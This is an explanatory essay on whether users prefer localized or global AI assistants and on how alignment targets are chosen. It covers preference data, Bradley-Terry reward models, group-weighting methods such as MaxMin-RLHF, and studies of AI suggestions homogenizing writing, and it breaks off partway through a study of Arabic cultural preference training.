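# Do Users Choose Localized AI over Global Assistants, and What Should Alignment Aim At?

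## What localized AI is and what counts as choosing it

Localized AI is AI adapted to a particular language, country or culture. The adaptation can be in the language model (the program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing) or in the product around it. Governments, including those of Singapore and Switzerland, have backed such systems, often as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state wants to build or run under its own control. But most chatbot users outside China use a global assistant, meaning a general chatbot that one company offers in most countries, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

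In an experiment in India, a local model's suggestions differed from a global model's on some topics but not others. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, asked 115 Indian participants to write short texts, including essays on their favourite festival and favourite food. Some saw autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others saw suggestions from Sarvam-M, made by the Indian company Sarvam AI. For the festival, GPT-4o suggested Christmas and Sarvam-M typically suggested Diwali. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, an American Independence Day custom. For food, both models leaned towards dishes like pizza and sushi. Across foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian.

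### How deep the adaptation goes

The nationality of the company is a poor guide, then. It helps more to ask what the developers actually changed.

The shallowest form of localization is a global model that speaks the local language. ChatGPT works in Malay, though OpenAI did not build it for Malaysia. In late 2024 Noor and Kanitroj (2025), in *Speaking in Code*, put one question about language and culture to ChatGPT and to SeaLLM, a Southeast Asian model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The answers, printed in a Carnegie Endowment annex, show that both chatbots replied to the Malay version in Indonesian, a closely related language. This was a single prompt, and the models are now old. But even flawless Malay would not show that a model fits Malaysian culture, because fluency and cultural fit are "distinct capabilities" (*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*,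 2026). Guay (2025), in *Why Countries Are Building Their Own ChatGPTs*, an article in a technology vendor's magazine, reports that Leslie Teo of the state-backed programme AI Singapore asked ChatGPT how best to eat durian, a pungent fruit. ChatGPT recommended waiting a few days after the fruit falls, as Singaporeans do. Thais tend to prefer it fresh-cut, so for them the advice reflected a neighbouring country's custom rather than a Western one.

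A developer can go further without retraining anything, by giving a global model local instructions. These might be text placed before every conversation that names the country, the school curriculum or the tone to take. The developer may also let the model look things up in local files before it answers, which *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classes as a hybrid of buying and building. The nearest commercial example is probably a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching methods, described in OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). OpenAI does not explain the technique, so the pilot may involve more than instructions. Under OpenAI's rules, localization may change language or tone but not the "substance or balance of facts", and where the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the user must be told.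 eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) describes a similar project for the United Arab Emirates, reportedly under way with the Abu Dhabi company G42.

Developers can localize more deeply by taking an open model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and training it further on local data. Engineers call the lighter versions of this fine-tuning. AI Singapore's SEA-LION family is the standard example. Its third version is built on Google's Gemma 2, and the Indonesian model Sahabat-AI is built on SEA-LION, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. Noor and Kanitroj explain that most Southeast Asian developers build on existing models because training one from scratch costs so much. Teo told Guay that he is wary of the word "sovereignty" for this reason.

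Further training may not make a model more local. The Indian model Sarvam-M was built from a French one, Mistral 3.1. When Agarwal and colleagues asked both whether a guest in India may pass the salt with only the left hand, Mistral correctly answered no and Sarvam-M answered yes. Over 29 such etiquette questions, accuracy fell from 61% for Mistral to 35% for Sarvam-M, where guessing would give 33%. On a separate quiz about Indian customs, three of the four Indian models compared with their foreign originals did worse. The researchers blame training data that was translated from English or too scarce. However, *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites work in which training on text in a culture's main language made a model's answers fit that culture better. These findings can both be true if the effect depends on how much of the text local people wrote themselves. The Indian models were also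 small and from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what a large, well-funded local model could do.

At the far end, developers train a model from scratch at home. The Vietnamese lab VinAI trained PhoGPT on 102 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Vietnamese. A home-trained model may still learn mostly from English. AI Singapore also trained its first SEA-LION from scratch, partly to avoid copyrighted data, and 64% of the training data was English, while 13% was in Southeast Asian languages. Those languages made up under 0.5% of the training data for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. In an early demonstration described by Computer Weekly, SEA-LION correctly explained what ASEAN, the regional bloc, is, while Llama 2 failed to identify it and replied in the wrong language. China is a better test of home training because its developers have far more native text to use. *The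 performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) reports that American models did worse than Chinese ones on traditional Chinese culture, especially on fill-in-the-blank questions and on the deeds of famous figures.

AI can also be localized as a product, meaning an app or service fitted to local habits, whatever model it runs on. UlizaMama, from the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, answers about 12,000 health questions a day from mothers who write in Swahili mixed with English and slang, many of them on basic phones. Jacaranda also has its own language model, UlizaLlama, which *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) includes in its survey of national projects. In Thailand, migrant workers have used SEA-LION to navigate cross-border law, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language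 AI*. A mother who texts UlizaMama has chosen a health service and has probably never thought about which model it uses.

### Default apps and default answers

A default is the option a person gets without choosing. The word has two uses here that are easy to confuse. The default app is the assistant a person starts with, for example because it came with their phone. The default answer is what a model gives when nobody has told it who is asking or what point of view to answer from.

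Default answers tend to reflect the outlook of the country where developers built the model. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that each group reflected the values of its home country. Changing the language of the question generally made no statistically significant difference, so a person who writes in Hindi may not get an answer that reflects Indian values. Developers can also change the default deliberately. According to *Cultural (In)Competence*, the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 filtered out training data that reflected specifically American views, and the model then scored worse on American-focused tests.

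Users or developers can also change the default answer through cultural prompting, which means telling a model to reply as someone from a named culture or for someone in it. When Agarwal and colleagues told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user, all of its first suggestions became Indian, but the prose around them stayed touristy, with spices that "tell a story".

A government could install a home-built assistant on every phone in the country, and the assistant could still give American answers by default. A user could also keep ChatGPT for years but instruct it to answer as a Tamil grandmother would. So staying with a default app isn't evidence that people like its default answers, which may be the only ones they have seen.

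### What people do, what they say and what they would choose

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what people's choices suggest they want. If a woman opens ChatGPT every morning and never opens a local rival, her revealed preference is for ChatGPT. But her habit may not show which service she would like better, because she may not know the rival exists, or she may stay because ChatGPT holds two years of her conversations. A choice screen, which makes users pick among rival services before continuing, reduces these problems but doesn't remove the advantage of a famous name.

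Stated preference is what people say they want. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports that 17 of 20 Chinese users interviewed strongly preferred Chinese-developed tools to American ones, and one described local AI as "ours". Twenty interviews are too few to represent a country, and it is easy to sound loyal in an interview. Still, the answers are evidence that some people care who made the tool, which usage figures cannot show.

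Informed preference is what a person would choose after trying the alternatives and while paying attention. Nobody can observe it directly, and the closest approach is a blind comparison, in which people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them. The Indian writing experiment was not a blind comparison, because each participant saw suggestions from at most one model. Blind comparisons also leave out a good reason for choosing a model, because they hide who made it, and a person may want her questions to stay with a company under her own country's laws.

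Market share alone doesn't show whether people like a local assistant. If its share is tiny, people may have tried it and dropped it, or they may not have tried it but would like it if they did.

### Counting users

Even revealed preference is hard to measure, because no public register records who uses which assistant. Researchers and journalists rely on a few indirect measures instead.

| Kind of figure | What it counts | What it tends to miss |
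|---|---|---|
| Company figures | Active accounts or people on the company's own service | What the same people do on rival services; the company also picks the definition and the moment |
| Panels | Apps and sites that recruited volunteers open, scaled up to a whole population | Small services that few panel members use; work devices |
| Web traffic | Visits to a website | Use through phone apps; one person with two devices looks like two |
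| Surveys | What people report using | Assistants that people use without realizing it; a question about "ever" gives a very different number from one about "daily" |
| Downloads | Installations of an app | Whether anyone opened it again |

Chatbot use is usually reported as monthly active users, an estimate of how many people open a service at least once a month. When people use several services, this number can make a service look more widely used than its share of sessions would. In a hypothetical country with 100 chatbot users, 60 open only a global assistant, 10 open only a local one, and 30 open both. The local assistant reaches 40% of users, but it has 31% of the total when the monthly users of both services (90 and 40) are added together. If the 30 people who use both open the global assistant 20 times a month and the local one twice, and everyone else opens their only assistant 20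 times, the local assistant gets about 13% of all sessions.

Downloads are an even looser measure of use, since people can install an app without using it. Guay cites a June 2025 count of 940 million downloads for ChatGPT, against 127 million for the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, to support the statement that ChatGPT is the most widely used consumer chatbot. The conclusion is no doubt right, even though the measure is loose. For models without a popular app, people sometimes use the stars that programmers give to projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Noor and Kanitroj found 282 stars for SEA-LION and 27,500 for Meta's Llama 3 in late 2024, and they treat the numbers as a sign of developers' interest and little more.

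Free trials inflate user counts. When a phone company includes a paid assistant in its tariff, every subscriber who opens it once counts as a monthly active user, and how many wanted it is unclear until the offer ends. Counts for a model can also be too low because people use it through another app. A panel that tracks smartphone apps, for example, would miss a mother texting UlizaMama from a basic phone. These counts also miss most business and government use. Lu and colleagues report that SkillsFuture Singapore, a public agency, runs a language model over 30,000 customer cases every quarter, which doesn't require any member of the public to open an app. This omission matters particularly for local models, because their makers often build them for public services or companies rather than to compete with ChatGPT. A low consumer count may therefore mean either that a project failed or that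 it wasn't meant for consumers.

### How people's choices train a model

Preferences also enter AI earlier, during training. After a model has learned to produce text, its developers collect preference data, which records the answers people chose when shown two or more. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It names the usual technique for training on this data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and says the document is meant to guide the people who create the data.

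The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person marks the better one. After many thousands of these judgments, the developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the human choices. In the common version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. The developers then adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

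Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer an essay suggestion about Diwali to one about Christmas. The reward model learns to score the Diwali suggestion about 0.85 higher. The assistant, trained to score high, may then suggest Diwali in far more than 70% of its answers, unless the conversation indicates who is asking. If most of the raters had preferred Christmas, it would have learned to suggest Christmas instead. So the default answer depends on which raters the developers chose, what guidelines the raters followed and how the developers combined their judgments.

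Those decisions amount to an alignment target, meaning whose wishes or values developers train a model to follow and how they combine them. OpenAI has written that if it trained models to follow its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A developer that declines to do that still has to choose a target, and there are three main candidates.

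- **User preference:** train the model towards the answers that its users choose, and treat their choices as the best available evidence of what serves them.
- **Group representation:** give cultural or national groups a guaranteed weight in how the model behaves, so that the groups with the most users or raters do not decide everything.
- **Individual choice of cultural frame:** let each person pick the norms, examples and assumptions from which the model answers, whether or not they match the person's nationality.

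## The case for aligning AI to what users prefer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the user-preference view bluntly in September 2025, when the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him whose morality ChatGPT follows. Altman answered that he wanted it to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view" and not his own (Fortune, 2025). In the transcript, Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*, he adds that for now this means the preferences of OpenAI's users, who he expects will come to resemble humanity as a whole. *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (Confino, 2024) reports that he had earlier raised a more literal version of the idea, in which AI would poll billions of people about their values.

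The argument starts from the fact that people in rich and poor countries alike took up the same few assistants, mostly without any government telling them to. Their reactions then help developers improve the assistants. Users also know their own needs better than a ministry or a committee does. A nurse in Lagos is better placed to judge whether an answer helped her write to a patient's family than an official who wants AI to express national values. Altman gave some support for this view when he told Carlson that OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and ethicists about its rules, yet users still convinced the company that some bans it had thought clear-cut were also blocking things that mattered.

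### Who already uses ChatGPT

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that over half of active users (those who had sent a message in the past week) mainly use a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Over the same period, the number of users rose on every continent, fastest in Africa and Asia. It also grew faster in countries low on the Human Development Index (a measure of income, schooling and life expectancy) than in the rest.

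These growth rates are relative to each region's starting point. A region that goes from 1 million users to 10 million has grown tenfold, while one that goes from 50 million to 150 million has only tripled but has added about eleven times as many people. So fast growth in Africa doesn't mean that Africans make up a large part of the user base. Language is also only a rough guide to country, since the count of English users includes Indians who write to ChatGPT in English and leaves out people in Texas who write in Spanish.

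Better evidence for the view is that people use ChatGPT more as they get to know it. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI left out anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days, so these users had some use for the service to begin with. The data also covers only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that such data probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

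### One model for every country

If users everywhere have settled on a global model, the natural policy is to adapt that model to each country, as OpenAI proposes. In its February 2026 statement on localization, the company argued that only a few countries can develop the most capable models and that the others need to adapt "the best available AI" to their circumstances. Its programme for governments, launched in 2025, promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how far OpenAI would customize ChatGPT. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business also sell forms of local control. An issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) concludes that these offers often change how a country depends on the companies without ending that dependence.

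But a government that orders a localized model may want something its citizens don't. According to eWeek, one person involved in the United Arab Emirates project said the chatbot should "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". A model trained to do that would follow the state's preference, whatever its users thought. OpenAI reportedly plans to keep the standard ChatGPT available there and change it only where the law requires. A defender of user preference should welcome that, since residents could then choose between the two.

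### How ratings become a single score

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links a reward model's scores to people's choices. Training the reward model means scoring answers so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Only the differences matter, since adding 10 to every score would leave each probability unchanged. So a score's absolute size doesn't measure how good the answer is.

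Problems arise when raters disagree. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad. Answer A advises her to decide for herself, and answer B advises her to settle it with her parents first. Raters in one country choose A 80% of the time, and raters in another choose it 20% of the time. If the developer pools their ratings, the best-fitting score difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the overall share of choices that went to A. That share depends on how many ratings each country supplied.

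Training then magnifies the difference, as with the Diwali suggestion. In the ideal case, the trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × score), where β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*). The last column below assumes that the untrained model gave A and B equally often and that β is 5.

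| Ratings from the first country | Pooled choices for A | r(A) − r(B) | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 1.05 | 99% |
| 75% | 65% | 0.62 | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 35% | −0.62 | 4% |

Raters' preferences are the same in every row of this example. When the first country supplies three quarters of the ratings, the assistant gives that country's preferred answer 96% of the time in both countries, even though raters in the second country chose the other answer four times out of five. The result depends on how many ratings each country supplies, which may not match how many users it has. A billion people could use an assistant while a few thousand contractors in a few countries supplied most of the comparisons.

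The pooled score can be wrong even when everyone rates equally often. Suppose two people mildly prefer A (a personal lead of 1 each) and a third strongly prefers B (a lead of 5). The first two pick A 73% of the time and the third almost never does, so A wins 49% of the pooled choices and the two answers look about equally good. But B is ahead by 1 when the three personal leads are averaged. The pooled score mostly misses the strength of the third person's preference because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this, in which pooled choices show no preference although one answer has the highest average value.

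This results from how preference models are fitted, not from an oversight in one company's software. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that a single Bradley-Terry fit treats disagreement between users as noise around a shared ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that pooled training amounts to a Borda count, an election rule that awards points according to how high each voter ranks an option, and here the raters are in effect the only voters.

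### A score for each person

Carlson pressed on the same weakness by asking whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. Altman replied that individual users should be free to hold that view, and that the AI shouldn't tell them they are wrong or immoral, though it might suggest another way of thinking about it. His answer moves the target from what users prefer on the whole to what each user prefers.

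The corresponding change to the mathematics is small. The developer replaces r(A) with r(A, u), the score that answer A gets from user u, and fits the same formula to each person's choices. In the example of the job abroad, users in the first country then tend to get A and users in the second tend to get B, regardless of how many ratings each country supplied. The developer can build these scores by training a separate score for each quality, such as brevity, warmth or deference to elders, and learning only how much weight each person gives to each quality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar design in which the weights change with the context.

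Getting enough data for a personal score is difficult. Suppose a user has compared two styles of answer ten times and picked the first style seven times. Someone with no preference would pick it at least seven times in about one case in six. A personal score also has to cover recipes, tax and grief as well as style. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* points out that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any single user, and that one person's choices may not help predict another's. The developer can't simply sort anonymous raters into types either, because there is "no hope to cluster users" if each has supplied only one comparison, according to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the types in a mixed group of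 raters at all, and that the developer would need people to rank three or more answers at a time.

A compromise is to fit a separate score for each group when the groups are known. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tested this with simulated comparisons built from existing ratings. It measured how far the worst-served group fell short of the best result, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For coffee ratings, that group's figure was 1.093 with separate scores and 1.227 with a pooled score. For ratings of completions, the figures were 1.059 and 1.318. So splitting the ratings helps the people whom pooling serves worst, at least when the groups differ in what they like. Nationality or culture may not define such groups, because people in one country may disagree with each other as much as with foreigners.

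### Whether choices show what people value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to user preferences as the target even if the developer had all the data it wanted. In reward modeling, a preference is only an ordering of two options. It might reflect a habit, a liking or a considered judgment, and it leaves out the person's reasons. A student in Jakarta who picks the shorter of two answers about dividing an inheritance may think its advice is fairer, or she may be in a hurry. Without knowing which, the developer can't predict what answer she would want to a question about a wedding.

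Preferences also adapt to what is available, an idea Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. This may be the most awkward part of the objection for localized AI, because a person who has only ever had advice that assumes an American family may come to find it normal, and her ratings will then support the default that shaped them. People also can't rank some options at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy while at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good, but if each option gets a single score, one must score higher or the two must tie.

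The usual reply is to aim at informed preferences instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution and suggest giving more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation. They also accept learned scores for narrow tasks where people readily trade one thing off against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing math homework. OpenAI lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as ChatGPT's leading uses. Much of that is presumably closer to doing homework than to deciding whether to emigrate, so this concession would apply to much of what people use ChatGPT for.

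The reply has a gap, though, because behaviour alone isn't enough to work out a person's informed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same actions fit many combinations of what a person wants and how she errs, including the absurd one in which she wants the opposite of everything she chooses. So the developer must add assumptions about human error that don't come from the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather train an assistant to meet a standard of good assistance that everyone affected has negotiated. They argue that developers partly do this already, because hired raters usually judge how well an answer follows instructions, not how much they personally like it.

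A defender of user preference can fairly ask who would write that standard, since the likely authors are the ministry and the committee again. I̶n̶

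## The case for representing cultural groups

Supporters of group representation can accept that people adopted ChatGPT freely. They object that the groups that provide the most ratings set the default answers for everyone else, and they want even small groups to have a guaranteed weight. They appeal to fairness towards small groups, respect for members of a culture, effects on a community that no individual user considers, and the danger of depending on a foreign supplier.

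Many of the people who now make this case build local models. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, told a technology summit in Bengaluru in November 2026 that it is "not a good thing" for India to be ChatGPT's largest user. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that he compared this to colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth: "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." Ganesh Ramakrishnan, the founding director of the government-funded Indian project BharatGen, emphasizes values more. In Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026), he lists "the values embedded in post-training" among the things India must control. Post-training is the stage at which developers use preference data.

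Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates Latam-GPT, a model for all of Latin America. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) describes training data from more than 30 institutions, including court decisions from Buenos Aires, Peruvian library records and Colombian school textbooks. The model is meant to be a shared base that each country can train further for its own uses, such as Mexican curricula or Colombian health records.

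### Fairness and recognition

People who lose one vote in a working democracy may win the next, but a cultural minority whose ratings go into a common pool loses on the same questions every time because its members are always fewer. This happened to the second country in the example of the job abroad, where the assistant gave the first country's answer 96% of the time in both countries. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would not change the result.

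The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka made this argument about states in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). Minority nations can be "outbid or outvoted" on decisions their culture needs in order to survive, a risk the majority doesn't face. Kymlicka thinks this should worry even someone who cares only about individual freedom, because people choose how to live from the options their culture makes available and meaningful. He also argues that a state can't escape the problem by staying neutral, because even without an official church it has to run its courts and schools in some language. Similarly, if a woman asks a chatbot for help planning her wedding and doesn't mention where she lives, the model has to assume something about who pays, how many guests come and how much say the parents have.

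The comparison with a state is limited, because an Indian who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it more easily than a French speaker in Quebec can escape Canadian law. The value of that freedom depends on whether the Indian user has a comparable assistant to switch to.

Charles Taylor, another Canadian philosopher, argues in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people form their sense of who they are partly from how others see them, so a demeaning or distorted picture of their group can injure them. He calls due recognition "a vital human need". Taylor had in mind cases like colonized peoples who came to accept a contemptuous image of themselves over generations. An autocomplete tool that keeps suggesting Christmas to a Hindu is much less serious, but a defender of group representation would answer that the tool makes this kind of mistake with millions of people, many times a day.

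Iris Marion Young's account fits AI more closely because it doesn't require contempt. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the American political theorist describes "cultural imperialism", in which a society treats a dominant group's experience as the human norm and other groups as deviations from it, if it represents them at all. She wants more for oppressed groups than a quota of raters would provide, including public money to organize themselves, a guarantee that decision-makers will consider their proposals, and a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as land use on Native American reservations. If developers adopted her remedy, a small language community could stop the release of a model that performed poorly in its language.

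### Effects that no single user weighs

If accepting an AI suggestion benefits a user by b but harms her community by c in total, spread evenly over N members, she bears only c/N of the harm. She gains by accepting whenever b is greater than c/N, but the community loses whenever c is greater than b. In a country of a billion people, she would still gain if c were nearly a billion times b. If AI does cause such harm, ratings won't show it, because each rater reports only what the answer was worth to her.

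Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, looked for a similar effect before the Sarvam-M experiment. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each wrote four short texts in English, on a favourite food, public figure and festival, plus an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote unaided. The researchers then measured how similar the texts were using embeddings, which represent each text as a long list of numbers. They also trained a classifier to guess each writer's country.

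| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier's accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier's accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The suggestions had a clearer effect on how people wrote than on what they wrote about. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, yet Indians who saw its suggestions were hardly more likely to choose it. Indians writing about Diwali without suggestions described religious worship and rituals, while those with suggestions tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could belong to almost any holiday. The suggestions moved Indians' writing further towards unaided American writing than they moved Americans'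 writing towards unaided Indian writing. Indians did benefit individually, finishing each text about 100 seconds sooner with suggestions.

These results are suggestive but less certain than the reported statistics imply. The significance test for similarity treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, though the same 118 people wrote all of them. The email result is based on 118 emails. Similarity scores can also change merely because texts get longer or shorter. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, traced a false finding about Reddit largely to changes in comment length. But after reviewing 31 studies, they judged that one-time comparisons using commercial embeddings, the method used here, were not at risk of this problem.

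The closest later test, which used a different design, is *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their predictions in advance and analysed emails from 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each person wrote to a boss three times in their own language: once alone, once with a direct AI draft and once with a deferential one full of apologies. The outcome was the number of apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. Compared with writing alone, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers with the direct draft, and Americans used 4.9 more with the deferential draft. Drafts in the style usual in their own country changed the count by only 0.2 for Japanese participants and 0.5 for Americans.

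So a model with Japanese habits would change American writing as readily as a Western model changes Japanese writing, which makes it more important who decides the default. The measured effect is probably exaggerated, though. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that differed most in style, and they left out anyone who didn't ask for a draft both times, including over a third of the Americans. On average, more than 85% of the remaining participants' final words came from the drafts, so a draft unlike their own style was almost bound to change their writing more. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, reports that language models make writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning.

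The claim that people's writing converges is fairly well supported. Whether this is a loss is a question of value, and a clerk asking for leave may be glad to sound like everyone else. Taylor offers one answer in his discussion of Quebec, where he points out that the language laws aim to ensure that people will still want French in the future, as well as to keep it available for those who want it now. Present users' choices, even taken together, can't express that aim, because it concerns people who haven't been born. Raghavan describes a different shared effect, in which Indians' questions help train foreign models, and the improved models attract more Indians. Each user contributes too little to this to have a reason to stop.

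### Depending on a foreign supplier

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying.

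Anthropic said the order didn't specify the government's security concerns and called the affair a "misunderstanding", according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30, after the company added safeguards. Global access returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

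The order named one company's models and lasted less than three weeks, but it showed how quickly a supplier's government can act. Customers abroad had no say in it. Shaastra reported that developers and policy analysts in India responded by calling for independent AI infrastructure. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI makes a Cantonese model, later said that nobody should be "tethered to anybody else who can turn it off" (Gordon, 2026, *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*).

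This is a good argument for having a model that no foreign government can withdraw, but a weaker one for giving cultural groups a weight in alignment. A downloaded model with American defaults, running on a computer in Delhi, would have kept working through June, while a model carefully trained on Indian preferences would have become unavailable if it had been one of the two that Anthropic withdrew.

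### How developers can give groups a fixed weight

The simplest methods are to recruit raters by group or to weight the ratings after collecting them. Suppose one country supplies 9,000 ratings and another 1,000, and the developer wants the two countries to count equally. Each rating's weight is the share its country should have divided by the share it has, so ratings from the first country count 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and those from the second count 0.5/0.1, or 5. Giving a small group more weight also gives more weight to chance variation in its ratings. If a country supplies only 100 ratings and 20% of its people truly prefer an answer, the share preferring it in the sample could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

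Equal weights also leave the developer with a single average. In the example of the job abroad, they would make the assistant give each country's answer half the time, to everybody. A more ambitious method, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed for language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), is to train the model for whichever group it serves worst. The developer looks for the behaviour π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

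min over g of S_g(π) − λ · D(π, π₀)

Here S_g(π) is the average score that group g gives the model's answers, and "min over g" is the lowest of these averages. D(π, π₀) measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour π₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving. In practice, the developer fits a separate score for each group, finds the group with the lowest average, and adjusts the model to raise it. The developer then checks again, because a different group may now be the lowest.

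Suppose two countries score three possible answers about the job abroad out of 10, and the first country supplies three quarters of the ratings.

| Answer | First country | Second country | Pooled average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide for yourself | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 2 |
| Settle it with your parents first | 2 | 9 | 3.75 | 2 |
| Talk to your parents, then decide | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

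The pooled average is highest for "decide for yourself", which the second country dislikes. The max-min rule selects the compromise. Equal weights would select it too, with an average of 7 against 5.5 for the others. The two methods give different results when helping the worst-off group lowers everyone else's scores a lot. For example, nine of ten groups might score one answer 9 while the tenth scores it 4, and all ten might score a second answer 5. The max-min rule selects the second answer, so nine groups lose four points each and the tenth gains one.

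Identifying the worst-off group is also technically difficult. Only the differences between scores matter, so a developer could raise all of one group's scores by the same amount without contradicting any rating, and that group might never count as the worst off again. Developers therefore need to measure each group's gains from a common starting point, such as the untrained model. Even then, a group whose raters choose more consistently will appear to have larger gains.

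Neither method is needed if the model can give different answers to different groups. The developer can label each pair of answers with a country and train the model to produce the answer preferred there. There is then no need to choose between the Lebanese answer and the Saudi one, as long as the model can identify the relevant country.

### What training on Arab preferences changed

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) presents ARABPREF, a dataset of this kind for the 22 countries of the Arab League. Half of its 31,060 training pairs are in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language that Arab countries share. Each pair contrasts a preferred behaviour with a discouraged one on one of 200 topics. On alcohol, for example, the preferred answers range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya,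 through drinking only in certain venues in Jordan, to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. Small countries are heavily overrepresented relative to their populations. Egypt has over a hundred times as many people as the Comoros but fewer than three times as many pairs.

The researchers trained several small open models on these pairs. One of their methods, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and simply makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They then asked GPT-4o to score the models' written answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. They also gave the models a multiple-choice quiz, usually with four options, in which some of the wrong answers were customs from other countries. These are the results in Arabic:

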